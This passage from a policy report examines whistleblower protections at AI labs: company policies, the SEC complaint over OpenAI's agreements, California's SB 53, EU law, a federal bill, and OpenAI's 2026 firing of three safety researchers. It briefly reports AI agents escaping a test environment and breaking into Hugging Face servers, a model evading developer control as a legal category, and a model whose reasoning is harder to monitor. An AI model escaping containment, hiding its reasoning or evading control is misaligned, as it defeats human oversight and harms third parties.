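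Anthropic gives staff a choice of people to report to and updates its board every quarter. A board member must be among those who can receive reports about the executive responsible for the scaling policy. However, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that the channel covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy, so it may not help an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak. According to Anthropic's log of policy versions, the company added reporting channels and a way to make informal inquiries in 2026. Neither company's framework includes the independent expert organisation that the signatories wanted.

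It is harder to tell from published policies whether a lab tolerates open criticism. OpenAI promises to protect good-faith internal debate and reports made to the authorities, but makes no general promise about speaking to the public. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If the researchers are right, OpenAI failed to meet the letter's request that labs allow open criticism. By OpenAI's account, the case is about how far an employee may share sensitive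 information, which was already the most disputed part of the letter.

In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to protect employees who give confidential information to the public after other processes fail. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) added in the notice accompanying its new policy that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

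OpenAI's appendix for the European Union comes closer to the letter's fourth request. It acknowledges that the law there may protect someone who goes to the media if an earlier report brought no appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Because this protection comes from legislation, a court can decide whether the employee met the conditions, which deals with part of Achiam's objection. A company's own policy is weaker protection because, as AIWI warns, employees often can't enforce it in court.

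### The letter and the Vox articles

Piper's sources were mostly unnamed, but they gave her documents about a single practice at OpenAI. The company could fix that practice, and former employees could report whether it had. The letter's signatories instead asked every advanced AI company to accept broad principles, which made it easy for OpenAI to reply that it agreed debate was important.

Signing by name let journalists and senators question the signatories, and let readers consider their expertise and possible biases, including the ties to effective altruism that the New York Times reported for some of the former employees. It also let Saunders keep making the case in public for months. The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously provided no documents. Their signatures suggested dissent inside the company, but readers couldn't tell what these employees had seen.

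The letter's main argument was that someone may know of a serious danger and have no illegal act to report, which the exit contracts could not have shown. The letter's effects are harder to trace. OpenAI had introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024 and dropped the nondisparagement clause in May, both before the letter appeared. It published its policy on raising concerns four months after the letter, but AIWI connects that decision to the controversy over the nondisparagement agreements.

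## Formal whistleblowing and the legal position of those who talk to the press

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they then wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024 to ask for an investigation.

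### The complaint to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers' lawyer alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred employees from communicating with the SEC about such violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The lawyer also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive any right to a whistleblower award. In large cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, so the waiver would have removed a strong reason to report violations.

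OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses did not exempt disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. A report of wrongdoing is nearly always critical, so someone who read the clauses literally could conclude that they barred reports to regulators.

The SEC has penalised companies for the wording of a contract alone, so OpenAI's usual defence, that it had never taken anyone's equity, would not have helped it much. Being private would not have helped either. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

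Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). No finding or penalty in the case has become public. Unlike Vox, the SEC could have fined OpenAI, but it investigates in confidence and can take years. The complaint itself became public because a congressional source gave it to the Washington Post.

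The complaint suited the SEC because it was about contract terms that an SEC rule forbids. An engineer who thinks a new model is dangerous has no obvious case to bring to the SEC unless the lab has misled investors about the danger.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California filled part of that gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have more duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was also known to be large. The list is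 probably longer now because of newer models.

Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee could already report a suspected breach of the law to the government. SB 53 expanded what lab staff could report by turning some of the labs' voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and avoid materially false statements about it. Hilton had worried in 2024 that an employee who saw OpenAI break its Preparedness Framework could tell only OpenAI, but that employee could now go to California's attorney general.

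A smaller group, which the law calls "covered employees", can also report a danger that breaks no law, as the Right to Warn signatories had wanted. These are people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that results in injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in injury or loss.

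A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
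- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial, but doesn't have to be right. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee doesn't have to report to the company first. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. If OpenAI tried to use its old exit agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting such a danger to the attorney general, it would break this law.

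Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. Every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. An employee who gets several empty updates in a row has a reason to go to the attorney general.

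An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a lab fires a safety engineer a month after she reports a biological weapons risk, and says it did so because she missed deadlines. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the lab to pay her lawyers. She can also ask for an order blocking the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up.

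### Who and what SB 53 leaves out

It isn't clear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI points out that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. A court may have to decide. The law mostly excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

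The threshold for harm is also unusually high. In New York, by comparison, an employee can report a danger to a single person. An AI employee would often have to estimate how many people a new kind of failure might hurt, and could lose protection if a court found the estimate unreasonable. The law counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that endangered hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify. A huge cyberattack would not qualify either if a person directed the model.

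Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how these limits could affect a real warning. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to a letter from members of Congress, described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees' warning was a good one, but SB 53 would have protected them for reporting a danger only if they had reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Otherwise they would have had to identify a law that OpenAI was breaking, such as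 the requirement to follow its own framework.

An employee may use the internal channel in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported worry has used the channel properly, but may still have no claim under this section if the company identifies and fires them.

The case for a narrower law is that the people responsible for handling serious incidents are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. A high threshold also means the state doesn't have to settle every technical disagreement inside a lab, and it limits how often employees take confidential material out of the lab. These are reasonable arguments for limiting the law to serious dangers, but weaker ones for excluding a contractor who discovered the danger.

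Even a report that qualifies may not prompt any action. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, against up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. Such a small fine would do little to deter a large lab, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit, which requires an employee willing to bring one.

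### Reports to the press and to outside groups

SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists or independent safety organisations. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, made this point in a post after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. He wrote that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who disclose to "private third parties or the press" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

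The statute supports him on who may receive a report about AI risk. The general whistleblower law adds public bodies holding an investigation or hearing, which would cover testimony to a legislature, but it adds no private recipients. Federal trade secrets law similarly lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. An employee can therefore show documents to a lawyer before deciding what to do, but that protection does not cover giving them to a reporter.

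Working conditions are one exception to Bullock's summary. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about their working conditions, and doesn't limit whom they may tell. Federal labour law gives non-supervisory employees overlapping rights. A safety researcher could probably tell a newspaper that her team was working 80-hour weeks to meet a launch date, but section 232.5 would not protect her if she handed over the test results, because it doesn't permit employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information.

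It is less clear whether the law should protect disclosures to safety groups. A private group has no legal power to correct a danger, and the public has no say in whom it hires or how well it keeps secrets. But LawAI itself says that California's agencies still need specialised expertise to evaluate these risks, and much of that expertise is in the private groups. The law currently protects employees who report a problem to an office that may not understand it, but not those who ask an outside specialist whether the problem is real.

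The European Union protects some disclosures to the public, as OpenAI's appendix acknowledges. Its 2019 whistleblower directive gives the authorities three months, or six in some cases, to take appropriate action on a reported breach of EU law before the person who reported it can go public. People can go public without waiting if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent, or that a report to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. An OpenAI employee in Dublin who reported a breach and heard nothing could eventually take it to a newspaper with legal protection, while a colleague in San Francisco who did the same could lose their job. The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, not danger in general.

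US Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI. The bill does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and it would have covered Saunders's complaint to the Senate about weak security. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away.

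The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not disclosures to the press. It went to a Senate committee, and Bullock did not mention it among existing protections in October 2026.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to do an independent audit. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

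OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began with an article in The Information on 1 September. It described the design of a new OpenAI model, Astra, which was said to perform better but to make its reasoning less visible to people monitoring it. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Journal's later reporting. In September the security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

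A suspected leak to a journalist started the search, but the reported reason for the dismissals was contact with an outside safety researcher. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny having been The Information's source. They wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the article had undermined their efforts to get several labs to agree to limits on models that people cannot monitor.

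In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of acting "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face and gave no specifics.

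The researchers each described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company thought he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he was working on commitments between labs, kept senior people informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

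These accounts contradict OpenAI's less than they seem to. Korbak may have been allowed to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. The letter says that OpenAI was writing its policies on such contacts during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. If so, he may have broken a rule that nobody had stated clearly. Nolan reported that OpenAI had also let both METR and Redwood in for six days after the break-in. Whether OpenAI had authorised a conversation could therefore depend on its timing and subject.

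The public still does not know what the three shared, or whether anyone with authority approved it. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has better reason to guard than a researcher's opinion about safety. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

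SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers for their outside contacts, whatever their motives. They might have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising objections inside the company. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and it would rely on their handling of information. An employee who shares material outside without clear permission therefore gives the company a defence, even if the law protects the employee's internal warnings.

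### What a reporter can and cannot protect

A reporter can promise not to name a source and can paraphrase a document if its exact wording might identify who supplied it. A promise of anonymity has some legal force. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed a source to seek damages from newspapers that had named him after promising not to.

Courts can sometimes order a reporter to break a promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from answering a grand jury's questions about their sources. California's constitution, by contrast, prevents judges from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to identify a source, though a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial can sometimes outweigh this. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from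 using subpoenas to find out who had given details of an unreleased product to news websites, partly because Apple had not first questioned its own employees under oath. A lab that sued in federal court under federal trade secrets law would face different and less certain rules on what a reporter must reveal.

An employer may be able to identify a source without the reporter's help. It can see who opened a file on its systems, and it can ask staff for their phones. Constantin reported that in OpenAI's case, investigators found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. The setting deletes the messages, but the chat can still show that people were in touch, and a suspicious employer may treat the setting as evidence that they had something to hide. Most Californian employees also work "at will", which means a company can fire them without proving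 misconduct, as long as the reason is not illegal.

Labs have good reasons to look for leaks. A model's design can be very valuable to a competitor, and details of a security weakness could help someone steal the model. Weeks before the dismissals became public, an OpenAI engineer was under arrest on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Saunders had told the Senate that OpenAI's security was too weak, and a company that took his warning seriously would watch its staff more closely.

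That scrutiny can fall on people who never spoke to a reporter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not know who gave The Information its story about Astra, but OpenAI ended up reading their messages in the search for that person.
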